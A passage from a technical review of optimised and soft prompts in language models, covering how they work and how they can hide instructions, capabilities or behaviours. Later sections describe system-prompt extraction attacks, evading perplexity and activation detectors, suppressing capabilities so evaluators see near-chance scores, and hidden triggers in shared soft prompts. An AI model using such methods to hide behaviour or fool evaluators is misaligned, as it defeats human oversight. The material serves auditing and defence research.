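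A description of a soft prompt may improve results even if the soft prompt contributed little to it. In the image experiments of *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, a model described the objects in each training picture with the soft prompt active, then summarised these descriptions as one instruction. This instruction raised the detection score from 10.8 to 12.5 out of 100, but the same procedure without the soft prompt raised it to 12.2. The soft prompt made the instruction better on ten of the twenty image collections and worse on the other ten.

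The vectors also contained useful information that the description missed. When the researchers inserted them directly into a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, the score was 11.6, compared with 9.3 for the written description and 9.9 for a plain list of object names. (The paper elsewhere gives 10.7 for what appears to be the same test of the vectors, which is still above the description.)

A successful test also can't show how the soft prompt works. The optimised prompts of Melamed and colleagues produce much the same responses as readable ones despite having very different text, so two prompts can have similar effects without working in the same way. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator can describe what a task is but not how the model solves it, because the instructions used in training don't include that information. The activations in the blog post also suggest that a soft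 prompt can work differently from a written instruction for the same task. The written instruction to be concise activated 532 features in one layer of the model. The soft prompt trained inside sentences activated only 36 of them, and the ordinary soft prompt activated five.

A description can also omit a flaw and still pass. Suppose an SNLI soft prompt overuses one label by five percentage points when a sentence contains the word "outside", and one example in fifty contains that word. Leaving this out would affect about one answer in a thousand. Kongsomjit and colleagues had 50 test examples per task, so their test would almost certainly miss the omission.

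## Are optimised inputs unlike anything the model was trained on, and does it matter?

Researchers often call optimised inputs "off-distribution", meaning unlike the text a model was trained on. The term covers three things. An input vector can lie far from every row of the embedding table. Real tokens can come in an order that hardly any writer would produce. Either kind of input can also push the model's activations into states that ordinary text rarely causes.

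An input can be unusual in one of these ways but not in another. A hard prompt consists of real token embeddings, even when its wording is odd. Hou and colleagues tuned vectors that still matched their original tokens but greatly changed the model's mathematics scores.

### Where soft prompts lie

Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, found that soft prompts occupy different regions of the embedding space from natural language. They warn that comparing soft prompts directly with words may therefore be misleading.

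A trained vector's final distance from real tokens depends heavily on where its training started. Radevski and colleagues searched for the real tokens nearest to their steering tokens on Qwen3-8B and Llama 8B. The steering token for French was nearest to "French", and the language tokens had cosine similarities of 0.44 to 0.52 with the names of their languages. The tokens for length limits were nearest to numbers such as "50" and "70". The learned "and" token had a cosine similarity of only 0.09 to 0.10 with its nearest match.

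Training may have contributed little to either result. Each language token started as the average of the embeddings in an instruction such as "Answer in French.", which has about four tokens. If those four embeddings had equal lengths and were at right angles to each other, their average would have a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$ to each of them. An untrained language token would then score about the same as the trained ones.

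The learned "and" started at zero, so its starting point favoured no word. Its similarity to the nearest token is close to what chance would give. The cosine similarity of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$, so the best match among 150,000 random directions would be about 0.07. For Gemma 3 4B, which has fewer dimensions and more tokens, the best match would be about 0.09, the same as for the soft prompt with "London" among its nearest tokens. These figures are only a rough guide because real embeddings don't point in random directions.

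Radevski and colleagues also tried other starting points for the "and" token on Qwen3-4B. The table shows accuracy on unseen pairs of behaviours, with and without the penalty that keeps the token's vector at right angles to the steering tokens.

| Starting point | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 66.9% | 69.1% |
| Embedding of the word "and" | 55.2% | 70.8% |
| Average of the steering tokens | 58.4% | 64.4% |

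On the pairs used in training, all six versions scored between 93.5% and 94.5%. A vector unlike those the model was trained on can evidently work as well as one that started at a real word. Without the penalty, vectors that started at real words did worse on new pairs than those that didn't.

Being close to a real word doesn't make an embedding behave like that word. In *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) trained 4,800 embeddings for 40 visual concepts on three models that connect text with images. They found working embeddings very close to unrelated words. One was nearest to "cat" but made an image generator draw a vase. Embeddings near unrelated words worked about as well as those near related ones, much as Khashabi and colleagues had found for language models.

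"Close" is also hard to define, because real embeddings are unevenly arranged. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests whether embeddings lie on a smooth surface. On a surface with $k$ dimensions, the number of tokens within a distance $r$ of a given token grows roughly as $r^k$. Around "#" in GPT-2, $k$ is about 53, so a 10% larger distance includes roughly 150 times as many tokens. If $k$ changes abruptly as $r$ grows, the surface has a sharp bend or a break there, or there is no surface.

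All four models tested had many such irregular tokens. In Pythia 6.9B, nearly all were word fragments or other short strings with little meaning of their own. Such strings are also common in optimised prompts. Robinson and colleagues expect prompts with irregular tokens to give less stable answers, but they infer this from a theorem about typical transformers and did not test it.

Patel and colleagues likewise expect the space between embeddings to be "highly jagged", so a point halfway between two words may not have a meaning halfway between theirs. Gradient descent can still work in such a space, but there may be no smooth region of normal inputs for a soft prompt to stay in.

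### Rare tokens in an odd order

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) provide the most systematic evidence on hard prompts in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*. They used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) to find unreadable "evil twins" of ordinary prompts for 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They also trained a small model on children's stories, using whole words as tokens so that its optimised prompts would contain no word fragments.

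The study's findings cover only twins that came reasonably close to the original prompt's effect, with a KL divergence of at most 10. The search met this threshold for 96% of the 1,200 prompts on the most successful model and 44% on the least successful one.

To see which tokens mattered, the researchers deleted each token in turn and measured how much the model's responses changed:

$$s_i = \mathrm{KL}(t \,\|\, t_{-i})$$

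Here $t_{-i}$ is the prompt $t$ without token $i$. The table shows two original prompts and their twins, the first pair from the story model and the second from Pythia-1.4B.

| Prompt | Most influential tokens |
|---|---|
| "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." | Full stop (14.80), "Tom" (7.65), "played" (2.13) |
| A twin that starts "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ends "glanced dancers." | Full stop (16.23), "Bee" (2.75), "dancers" (0.74) |
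| "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website." | Full stop (4.00), "Construct" (2.04), "book" (1.74) |
| A twin that contains "books", "gateway" and "URL" | "?)." at the end (3.68), "URL" (2.65), ":**" (0.77) |

In most optimised prompts, one token had far more influence than the rest. It was often a punctuation mark, probably because the model predicts its response from the last position. Nouns were the largest group among the other influential tokens. Ordinary prompts also depend mainly on punctuation and nouns, so this pattern does not distinguish optimised prompts from them.

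Melamed and colleagues had the training text for two models, and found that optimised prompts used more of the tokens that were rare in that text than the original prompts did. Their tokens were also spread more evenly over the vocabulary. Evenness can be measured by dividing the entropy of the token frequencies by its maximum, so that 1 means every token is equally common. On Pythia, the original prompts scored 0.80 and the optimised ones 0.93.

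The researchers suggest that rare tokens give the search a stronger signal because the model had little training on them. Another possible explanation is that most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare, and GCG draws its candidates from lists made without regard to how common each token is. A search that picked tokens uniformly at random would also produce mostly rare ones.

### A different route to the same answer

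Melamed and colleagues then checked whether optimised prompts produce different activations inside the model. At each layer, they recorded the activations at the last token and picked out those whose averages differed most between original and optimised prompts. A simple classifier could tell the two groups apart with high accuracy, even from very few of these activations. Classifiers given two sets of ordinary prompts did little better than chance, as expected.

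In a second control, classifiers also did little better than chance at telling ordinary prompts from randomly generated ones. Taken at face value, this means that the successful classifiers detect something specific to optimisation, not just gibberish. But the result is hard to explain, because random strings usually end in an unusual token, which alone should make them easy to recognise. An optimised prompt that ends in "?)." instead of a full stop could be recognisable in the same way, so part of the classifiers' success may come from the last token alone.

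Melamed and colleagues found that, for most layers, setting the most distinctive activations to zero harmed optimised prompts about as much as ordinary ones. They had expected it to harm optimised prompts more.

They also converted the activations at each layer into predictions of the next token. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions for an original prompt and its twin were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers, and became similar again in the last few.

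Soft prompts can cause much stranger activations. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* measures this with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break a model's activations down into a small number of features and rebuild them. Because it was trained on ordinary text, it rebuilds unusual activations badly. For the soft prompt placed directly before the user's message and trained to make answers concise, the error at layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B was roughly 50 times as large as for random tokens. The error for the Spanish soft prompt was much closer to normal.

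Despite its unusual activations, the soft prompt reproduced nearly all of the intended effect, so such activations don't mean that a prompt has failed. They may have side effects, though. A soft prompt that imitated the brooding narrator made the model repeat itself, as in "a scrim of grey, a scrim of wet, a scrim of bone". The version trained inside sentences had more normal activations and did not make the model repeat itself this way, but the post compares only one sample of each.

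### Copying, editing and moving a prompt

A hard prompt can stop working when someone copies it as text, because the tokeniser may split the text into different tokens. Wallace and colleagues rarely had this problem with their short sequences, but the risk grows with length. If each pair of neighbouring tokens independently has a 2% chance of being split differently, a four-token sequence, with three pairs, has a 94% chance of staying intact, while a 20-token prompt, with 19 pairs, has a 68% chance. When a prompt doesn't stay intact, its reported loss was measured on an input that nobody can type. The problem doesn't affect people who can send token IDs directly, or soft prompts, which never pass through the tokeniser.

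Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched on two models with different tokenisers, so at every step they converted each candidate to text and tokenised it again for each model. This takes little computation compared with running the models, but the number of tokens can change from one step to the next.

Small edits are another risk. Melamed and colleagues cite earlier studies in which optimised prompts lost much of their effect when researchers removed, changed or reordered tokens, and another study which found that many tokens in such prompts are filler. These findings are compatible, because the damage depends on whether an edit affects an influential token or filler. Ordinary prompts can also be sensitive to small edits. In another example from the story model, deleting the full stop from the original prompt scored 17.82, while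 deleting the final exclamation mark from its twin scored 14.04.

Transfer between models is the least predictable of the three. Wallace and colleagues called their triggers universal because the same few tokens worked on any input text. Universality in this sense doesn't imply transfer to other models, but they added, citing earlier work, that universal attacks often do transfer. Later results vary widely. Akar's German suffixes worked well on some related models and hardly at all on another. Trabucco and colleagues' embeddings were specific to one model, and even to the word training had started from.

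*Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) offers a possible explanation for why some triggers transfer between models. In its early results, triggers lay closest to the text they were trained to produce and to other text with a similar meaning. The model may therefore process a trigger as meaningful input, in which case the trigger might have the same meaning for other models. The paper leaves transfer as an open problem.

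### Do unreadable prompts carry meaning?

Duan and colleagues tested this idea by searching for unreadable strings with a definite meaning. They started with an ordinary sentence $S$, shuffled its words and inserted some exclamation marks. A search similar to GCG then looked for a string $x$ from which two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, could reconstruct the sentence:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \sum_M \sum_\tau \log p_M(S \mid x, \tau)$$

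Here $M$ stands for the models and $\tau$ for the instructions to reconstruct the text. For a sentence about a girl who collects starfish, the result is a jumble of code, German and stray words. It still contains "starfish", "arms" and the numbers 7, 5 and 14.

The researchers then asked ordinary questions about the unreadable texts. Some texts described things that don't exist, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Others were 100 easy arithmetic word problems. The table shows the average accuracy for the two models used in the search and five others, including GPT-4o.

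| Text | Invented facts: search models | Invented facts: other models | Arithmetic: search models | Arithmetic: other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 98% | 74% | 88% |
| Shuffled words | 48% | 54% | 16% | 27% |
| Optimised | 90% | 80% | 31% | 54% |

The optimised strings transferred to the other models, where they beat shuffled words by about 26 points on both tests, so the search did more than preserve keywords. They worked particularly well on the largest open model, Llama-3-70B (93% on invented facts and 75% on arithmetic), and less well on the 8-billion-parameter version (63% and 50%). Models that handle messy text well also seem to handle these strings well.

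But shuffled words alone gave more than half the original accuracy on invented facts. The search also started from the sentence's own words and rewarded only strings from which models could recover the sentence. Most prompt searches have no such recovery requirement. The results show that gibberish can carry meaning between models, but not that gibberish from other searches usually does.

Duan and colleagues also used unreadable instructions as training data. They replaced the instructions in LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples for teaching models to answer requests, and kept the answers. The resulting models did about as well as models trained on the readable instructions, winning 49.7% of comparisons with them.

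This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can learn a great deal from the answers alone. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama-3-8B scored 53.0% after training with readable instructions, 57.9% with unreadable ones, 56.9% with random tokens in their place and 60.4% with no instructions. The instructions did seem to matter for Llama-3-70B, which scored 74.8% with readable instructions, 69.3% with unreadable ones, 66.8% with random tokens and 55.9% with none.

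Bailey and colleagues studied free vectors, while Duan and colleagues studied real tokens that still contain pieces of the original sentence. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, despite their titles. The results of Melamed and colleagues fit both views, since their prompts caused unusual activations and produced nearly the same responses as ordinary text. So an unusual input can work very well on the model used in the search. Whether it works on other models probably depends on how much of its content they can recognise.

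### What it costs to stay close to normal text

A common remedy is to add a perplexity penalty to the loss. Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, did this with a method called FluentPrompt, which they tested on GPT-2 Large. It minimises

$$-(1-\lambda)\log p(y \mid t, x) \;-\; \lambda \log p(t)$$

where $t$ is the prompt, $x$ the text to classify, $y$ the correct label and $\lambda$ the weight on fluency. After each gradient step, the method adds some random noise and projects the vectors back to real tokens. The noise fades over time and makes repeated searches find more varied prompts.

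On film reviews, the model scored 66.5% without a prompt. An unreadable five-token prompt with a perplexity above a million raised this to 87.6%. FluentPrompt reached 87.5% with `Kubrick, "The Shining`, which has a perplexity of 13.

Longer prompts even seemed to benefit from the penalty. This table gives average accuracy for ten-token prompts, with $\lambda$ at 0 or 0.003.

| Task | No penalty | Penalty |
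|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 87.6% | 88.9% |
| Product reviews | 75.3% | 86.4% |
| News topics | 74.6% | 76.4% |

The large gain on product reviews is suspect for two reasons. First, the searches without the penalty probably went badly, since their ten-token prompts did no better than an empty prompt (75.8%), although a five-token prompt found without the penalty had reached 82.2%. Second, Shi and colleagues tried five values of $\lambda$ above zero and reported the best.

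Typical prompts were not fluent either. The average log perplexity on film reviews fell from 13.75 to 9.86, but if these are natural logarithms, 9.86 still corresponds to a perplexity of about 19,000. The readable examples are among the best that the method found.

Even a fluent prompt can be misleading. One prompt for film reviews was the word "disappointing" followed by line breaks and a quotation mark, and it gave 84.4% accuracy on positive and negative reviews together. Shi and colleagues suggest that such prompts correct a bias. If GPT-2 tends to favour the positive label before it is given a review, a negative word makes the two labels more equally likely. To test this, they gave the model a neutral text, "This is a movie review", and measured how evenly it divided its probability between the labels. The effective prompts mostly gave a more even split than an empty prompt or handwritten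 ones.

These results look much better than those of Patel and colleagues, whose perplexity penalty clearly lowered accuracy on film reviews. The two studies used different models, search methods and penalty weights, so neither shows how much requiring fluency lowers performance in general.

In fluent search, a language model writes or rewrites the candidate prompts. This avoids generating most odd token sequences and can help with transfer, but it narrows the search. It is unknown whether fluent optimised prompts still cause unusual activations, because Melamed and colleagues studied only prompts found with GCG.

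For soft prompts, penalising distance from real embeddings reduces accuracy only slightly but also achieves little, as the misleading prompts of Khashabi and colleagues showed. Training the vectors inside ordinary sentences seems more promising, because it brings the activations closer to normal. For the soft prompt for concise answers, this removed most of the excess error at layer 17 without reducing performance. For the brooding narrator prompt, the error fell from 0.209 to 0.053, but the model imitated the narrator less closely.

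## How can optimised inputs hide an instruction, a capability or a behaviour?

People can use an optimised input to hide things from anyone who inspects a model, because the input can work well even if nobody can read it. The operator of a service can hide an instruction from its users, or a capability from everyone who tests the service. Someone who publishes a soft prompt can hide a behaviour from the people who download it.

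### Replacing a confidential prompt

Companies often adapt a general model to one job with a system prompt, which is text that the service puts before every user's message. Many treat this text as a trade secret, but users can often get the model to repeat it. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (Pape, Mavali and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing the text with a soft prompt that has the same effect, so the model has no text to repeat.

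The original prompts combined a task, such as answering questions, with a style, such as "Reply with a pirate accent." An 8-billion-parameter Llama model first answered 640 questions with the original prompt. Gradient descent then started from the embeddings of ten random tokens and adjusted them until the model gave similar answers. The loss combined the log loss on the original answers with the KL divergence between the two output distributions, and covered only the first 15 tokens of each answer.

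Pape and colleagues also used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) to search for real tokens with the same effect. The resulting strings were garbled but still revealed the instruction. For example, the one that replaced the pirate instruction ended in "Speak pirate tone". When the search penalised readable strings, the model's answers matched the originals less closely, probably because a prompt made of tokens needs some recognisable words to produce a particular style.

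The table compares answers under each replacement with answers under the original prompt. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share. Sampling varies the model's wording, so even two sets of answers under the original prompt differ.

| System prompt | BLEU, questions | BLEU, news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 13.8 |
| Optimised tokens | 33.0 | not tested |
| Soft prompt | 40.3 | 46.6 |
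| Original, sampled again | 37.1 | 42.4 |

The soft prompt's answers seem to match the original prompt's answers better than the original prompt's answers match each other. Pape and colleagues suggest that soft prompts may make the answers more consistent. But they also measured the soft prompt on the test examples throughout the search and reported its best value on each measure. Part of its lead may therefore be luck, since the original prompt's results were not selected this way.

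### Three attempts to recover the prompt

In the first recovery test, the attacker could only chat with the model. Pape and colleagues sent 105 queries designed to extract system prompts. With the original pirate prompt, an average of 15.5 of them revealed every sentence word for word, and about 27 revealed at least 90% of the prompt's tokens. With the soft prompts, no query did either for any of the seven styles.

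This result is weaker than it sounds because a soft prompt contains no sentences to reveal. When one query asked for all the sentences in the chat, the model replied in a pirate accent that there were none to repeat. Anyone who reads that reply can recognise the accent and write a similar prompt. A long prompt of confidential rules would be harder to guess from the answers, but the recovery tests covered only short prompts.

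In the second test, the attacker had the model's weights and the soft prompt, and used projection to turn the prompt's vectors into tokens. Most of these were the random tokens the search had started from. A few words related to the original prompt, such as "summary", also appeared, but an attacker who didn't know that prompt could not have picked them out.

In the third test, the attacker searched for fluent text with the same effect as the soft prompt. Optimising vectors revealed nothing more. Optimising real tokens recovered fragments such as "Write English in pirate accents" and "southern accent please", again surrounded by nonsense. Pape and colleagues consider this attack unrealistic because it requires both the weights and the exact vectors. But Melamed and colleagues found their "evil twins" using only a model's responses and a copy of the model to search on, so a service built on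 an open model may be easier to attack than the test suggests. None of the tests used a method like InSPEcT, which extracts a description from a soft prompt's activations.

Obfuscation also doesn't stop a thief from using the stolen vectors on the same model without understanding them.

### A hidden mark of ownership

Prompt owners may want to prove that someone else is using their prompt, which is difficult when the suspected thief runs it inside an application that shows only the model's answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PromptCOS*, hide a mark in the prompt that the owner can check from those answers. When the owner sends a secret five-token query, the model writes a particular three-token sequence, and on other queries it behaves normally.

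To embed the mark, the program inserts five extra tokens into the prompt and allows five of the prompt's own tokens to change. A search similar to GCG then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{mark}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{task}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{delete}}$$

The first term falls as the secret query becomes more likely to produce the mark. The second falls as the prompt does better at its ordinary task. The third falls as the prompt does worse at that task without the five extra tokens, so a thief who finds and deletes them is left with a damaged prompt. The search also adjusts the secret query and the mark.

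Random sampling can prevent the mark from appearing at a fixed place, so the search trains the model to write it twice. The owner then slides a window along the answer and counts how many characters match the mark. If the mark were "lamp river" and the answer contained "lamp rivet", nine of the ten characters would match, giving a similarity of 0.9.

Across eight combinations of model and task, Yang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.99 with marked prompts and 0.17 with unmarked ones. The mark reduced accuracy by at most 0.58 percentage points, and average accuracy rose slightly. In a test on one model, similarity fell to 0.42 without the repetition.

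The researchers also tried to remove the mark by adding irrelevant tokens, instructing the model not to produce suspicious output, optimising the prompt again, and deleting the extra tokens. The mark clearly weakened only when they added more than 12 irrelevant tokens or deleted more than two of the five extra tokens, and either change made the prompt unusable.

These attempts did not include rewriting the whole prompt in other words, which Yang and colleagues expect would ruin an optimised prompt. The largest model in the tests had 7 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues also assume that a thief will use a similar model, because optimised prompts transfer poorly between models. This may be wrong for readable prompts, since GEPA's prompts, for example, worked well on a model from another developer.

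### Suppressing a capability

Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. Most methods change the weights, but an optimised input can produce a similar effect for people who use the model through a service.

Bhaila, Van and Wu (2024), in *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained a soft prompt to do this. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on all the data, to make sure it had something to forget, and then froze it. The loss for the soft prompt had three parts:

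$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{keep}} + \beta\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

$L_{\text{forget}}$ rewards an uninformative answer such as "unknown" on the data to be forgotten. $L_{\text{keep}}$ rewards correct answers on all other data, and $L_{\text{KL}}$ penalises changes to the model's output distribution on that other data. The table shows accuracy on new examples.

| Data to forget | Forget: before | Forget: after | Keep: before | Keep: after |
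|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews naming certain people | 96.1% | 16.1% | 95.6% | 94.9% |
| Certain groups of Yelp reviews | 98.8% | 60.2% | 98.4% | 89.6% |
| Biosecurity questions (other science kept) | 62.7% | 3.2% | 91.8% | 89.7% |

The method worked worst on Yelp, where the reviews are longer. Bhaila and colleagues suspect that the extra context makes the sentiment harder to suppress.

The biosecurity score of 3.2% is too low to look like ignorance, even though it seems to be the best result. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing about the subject should get about 25% right by guessing. LLaMA-2-7B scored 23.6% before its fine-tuning. An examiner who sees a score far below chance can tell that something is suppressing the correct answers.

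Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, tried to imitate ignorance instead. A small separate classifier reads each prompt $x$ and gives a probability $c(x)$ that it concerns the topic to be forgotten. If this probability reaches a threshold $\tau$, the program disturbs the embeddings $E(x)$ before the model receives them:

$$\text{input} = \begin{cases} E(x) + \text{noise of strength } \sigma & \text{if } c(x) \ge \tau \\ E(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

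The noise affects only the first number in each token's embedding. The search therefore has just one unknown, $\sigma$, and needs no gradient from the model. If $d(\sigma)$ is the gap between the model's accuracy and the 25% expected from guessing, two evaluations give its approximate slope:

$$\frac{d(\sigma+\mu) - d(\sigma-\mu)}{2\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is a small step. Liu and colleagues found $\sigma$ on one 7-billion-parameter model, using 100 artificial questions, and applied the same value to 100 models. This table gives accuracy before and after for the smallest and largest of the five models in their main comparison. The first three columns come from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and the last from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

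| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.2% → 24.7% | 48.3% → 26.5% | 43.1% → 24.4% | 58.9% → 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat (236B) | 76.5% → 23.2% | 57.4% → 27.0% | 48.9% → 23.8% | 74.7% → 74.7% |

The method also lowered Zephyr's accuracy on law from 45.0% to 24.5%, while its accuracy on jurisprudence, a closely related subject, stayed at 74.1%. RMU, a method that changes the weights, lowered accuracy on jurisprudence to 37.0%.

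The unchanged scores mainly reflect the quality of the classifier. When it doesn't flag a question, the model receives the same input as before and gives the same answer. The model therefore also answers a hazardous question with its full knowledge if the classifier misses it. If the classifier missed 5% of the biology questions, Zephyr's average would be about 27%, still close to guessing, so a low average is poor evidence that every question is handled safely.

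### Why the capability returns

Both methods leave the model's knowledge in its weights, so removing Bhaila and colleagues' soft prompt would return the biosecurity score to 62.7% without retraining. Skipping the classifier in Liu and colleagues' method has the same effect.

Liu and colleagues assume that users can't access the weights, so their method can protect a hosted service, as long as every request passes through the classifier, but not an open model that people run themselves. Bhaila and colleagues did not test their soft prompt against attempts to get around it. Methods that change the weights have no separate classifier or soft prompt that someone could remove, although researchers have sometimes recovered knowledge from those models too.

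An operator could also use input-level suppression to make a model look less capable in an evaluation. An examiner who tests only the service would mistake the scores near 25% for a lack of knowledge. Testing the bare model, with every soft prompt, filter and classifier switched off, would avoid this mistake, but it requires the operator's cooperation and a way to confirm that nothing remains in place.

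### Hidden effects in a shared soft prompt

A soft prompt is small enough to share as a file. Someone might download one made of 20 vectors for summarising customer emails, with a description of the task and a good test score. For a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, the file holds 81,920 numbers. Inspecting these numbers, or the tokens nearest to each vector, doesn't reliably show whether the prompt will also make the summaries favour a certain brand.

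The unlearning results show that a soft prompt can change behaviour on a narrow subject and barely affect the rest. In the film-review test, only 610 of the 20,465 test reviews concerned the chosen people. Overall accuracy was 92.6% with the soft prompt and 95.6% without it. A user who checked only the overall score might accept this drop without noticing that the model got five out of six of those 610 reviews wrong.

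Testing before use should therefore cover different subjects, languages and types of user, and compare the answers with those the model gives to an ordinary written instruction. Testing can still miss rare effects. If a behaviour appears on one input in 1,000, a random test of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 inputs.

Random testing is very unlikely to find a specific trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{22}$ five-token queries, and only a few might activate a mark like the one in *PromptCOS*. That mark belongs to the prompt's owner and does no harm, but it has only a small effect on ordinary accuracy, so a standard test might reveal little about a harmful mark.

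### Changing the strength of a safety instruction

Even when an instruction is visible, its strength can be hidden. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) optimised inputs so that a safety instruction affected a model strongly on harmful requests and hardly at all on harmless ones. They estimated the strength of the effect by comparing the model's activations with and without the instruction. A single setting controlled how much the optimisation avoided effects on harmless requests.

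The instruction was one sentence that told Gemma 3 1B to be helpful and honest and to refuse dangerous requests. With this sentence alone, the model complied with 13.8% of harmful requests and refused 19.6% of harmless ones. The table shows the change in percentage points for the best example of each kind of input.

| Input | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | +12.7 | −8.0 |
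| Soft prompt in place of the instruction | −3.9 | −4.0 |
| Instruction and optimised tokens | −2.8 | −3.6 |
| Instruction and more readable tokens | −3.0 | −0.8 |
| Instruction and soft suffix | −4.7 | +1.3 |

Dherin and colleagues selected 11 promising versions each of the soft prompts and the unrestricted tokens during the search, and 10 of each still improved both rates on new requests. Only 31 of 65 versions of the more readable tokens did. The versions came from different stages of the same searches, so their results are not independent. The researchers also picked the best examples by their results on the new requests, which probably makes the gains look larger than they are.

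The experiments cover only two sizes of Gemma, and no kind of input worked equally well on all the outside benchmarks.

When the setting gave little weight to harmless requests, the model answered fewer than 2% of harmful requests but refused more than half of the harmless ones. In the version with a soft suffix, a text log would show the same written instruction whatever the setting, but not how strongly it affected the model. An auditor would have to measure both rates with the suffix in place.

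### Detecting and recording optimised inputs

A perplexity check can reject text to which a language model assigns very low probability. It catches many strings produced by GCG, but it can easily miss a short string in a long prompt. If 480 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and another 20 tokens have a perplexity of one million, the perplexity of the whole text is only about 31. Checking short stretches separately solves this problem but raises more false alarms on code, names and unusual languages.

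Perplexity checks miss optimised prompts that are fluent, such as the best ones FluentPrompt found. They can't be applied to a soft prompt in the usual way, because its vectors have no token probabilities. Yang and colleagues point out that automatically optimised system prompts are often unreadable, so an unusual prompt isn't necessarily malicious. A thief could also use a perplexity check to reject the owner's secret query.

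A service that accepts only text prevents users from supplying soft prompts or altered embeddings. This also blocks legitimate uses of soft prompts, and users can still enter optimised tokens. The restriction protects only the operator, since it doesn't help users detect whether the operator has inserted vectors behind the text interface, a practice that Pape and colleagues propose.

Activations offer another way to detect optimised inputs. Melamed and colleagues could use them to distinguish optimised prompts from ordinary ones, but researchers have also shown that optimised inputs can mislead detectors that use activations.

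The operator can also record the exact vectors that the model received. Ten vectors for the Llama model in the obfuscation experiments take up about 82 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. With this record, an auditor who has the same model can repeat a conversation with and without the soft prompt and compare the results. If the operator also provides the original text prompt, the auditor can check whether it and the soft prompt produce similar answers.

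A record of the user's text alone would not show whether the method of Liu and colleagues had disturbed its embeddings, because the text is the same either way. The disturbed embeddings of a 1,000-token prompt take up about 8 megabytes in a model with 4,096 numbers per token. Storing the classifier's decision, the strength of the noise and the random seed takes far less space and allows an auditor to recreate the embeddings.

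Such a record preserves the evidence but doesn't explain it, so an auditor still has to find the inputs on which a hidden behaviour appears. The auditor also has to trust that the operator recorded the vectors actually in use. Pape and colleagues urge developers who obfuscate a prompt to disclose this to auditors where appropriate, but note that companies generally have no obligation to reveal their system prompts.

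## Can the same search expose hidden behaviour and help to remove it?

An auditor who suspects a hidden behaviour can search for an input that produces it, instead of testing inputs at random. The auditor first defines the behaviour as something a program can score, such as wrong answers to easy science questions, and then uses a search like those in earlier sections to find inputs that raise the score. Quick success suggests that the behaviour was easy to reach, and a long search without success suggests that the model may lack it, but both inferences can be wrong.

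### Counting vectors

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, measures how accessible a behaviour is by the length of the shortest soft prompt that produces it, and calls this length the conditional distance. For a model $M$, a set of examples $D$ and a loss threshold $T$, it is

$$C(M, D, T) = \min\{\,n : L(M, D, n) \le T\,\}$$

where $L(M, D, n)$ is the loss after training a soft prompt of $n$ vectors. Many tasks have no natural threshold, so Nordby mostly looks for the length at which one more vector stops helping:

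$$S(M, D) = \min\{\,n : L(M, D, n) - L(M, D, n+1) \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

(The paper prints the two losses in the opposite order, but then any length at which the loss was still falling would qualify.)

The main tests used Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, which are small by current standards. The table shows the loss for soft prompts of different lengths. The chess results are for the 160-million-parameter model, and the rest are for the 410-million-parameter model.

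| Task | No vectors | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict ordinary text | 2.64 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Repeat one token | 19.8 | 0.158 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat nine tokens | 15.5 | 2.82 | 1.82 | 0.557 | 0.002 |
| Predict eight tokens ahead | 12.3 | 7.48 | 7.26 | 7.16 | 7.10 |
| Find a path on an 8×8 board | 3.69 | 1.08 | 0.635 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Predict chess moves | 2.40 | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.01 |

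With a threshold of 0.1, the distance is between two and four vectors for repeating one token, and between 17 and 64 for repeating nine tokens. Nordby did not test the lengths in between.

Predicting ordinary text serves as a control. The models' original training had already optimised them for this, so a large improvement from a soft prompt would suggest that a model had been predicting worse than it could. Nordby found no improvement on the original training data.

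In the pathfinding task, 16 vectors did better than 64, although the longer prompt should be able to do at least as well. Nordby had limited computing power and stopped most runs while the loss was still falling. The measured distance therefore depends on both the model and the quality of the search.

On chess, the loss kept falling as the soft prompt grew, and reached 0.91 with 1,024 vectors. But even the best model struggled to write legal moves. Nordby suspects that the vectors mainly improved surface features such as the notation, so the large drop in loss is a poor measure of any hidden ability to play chess.

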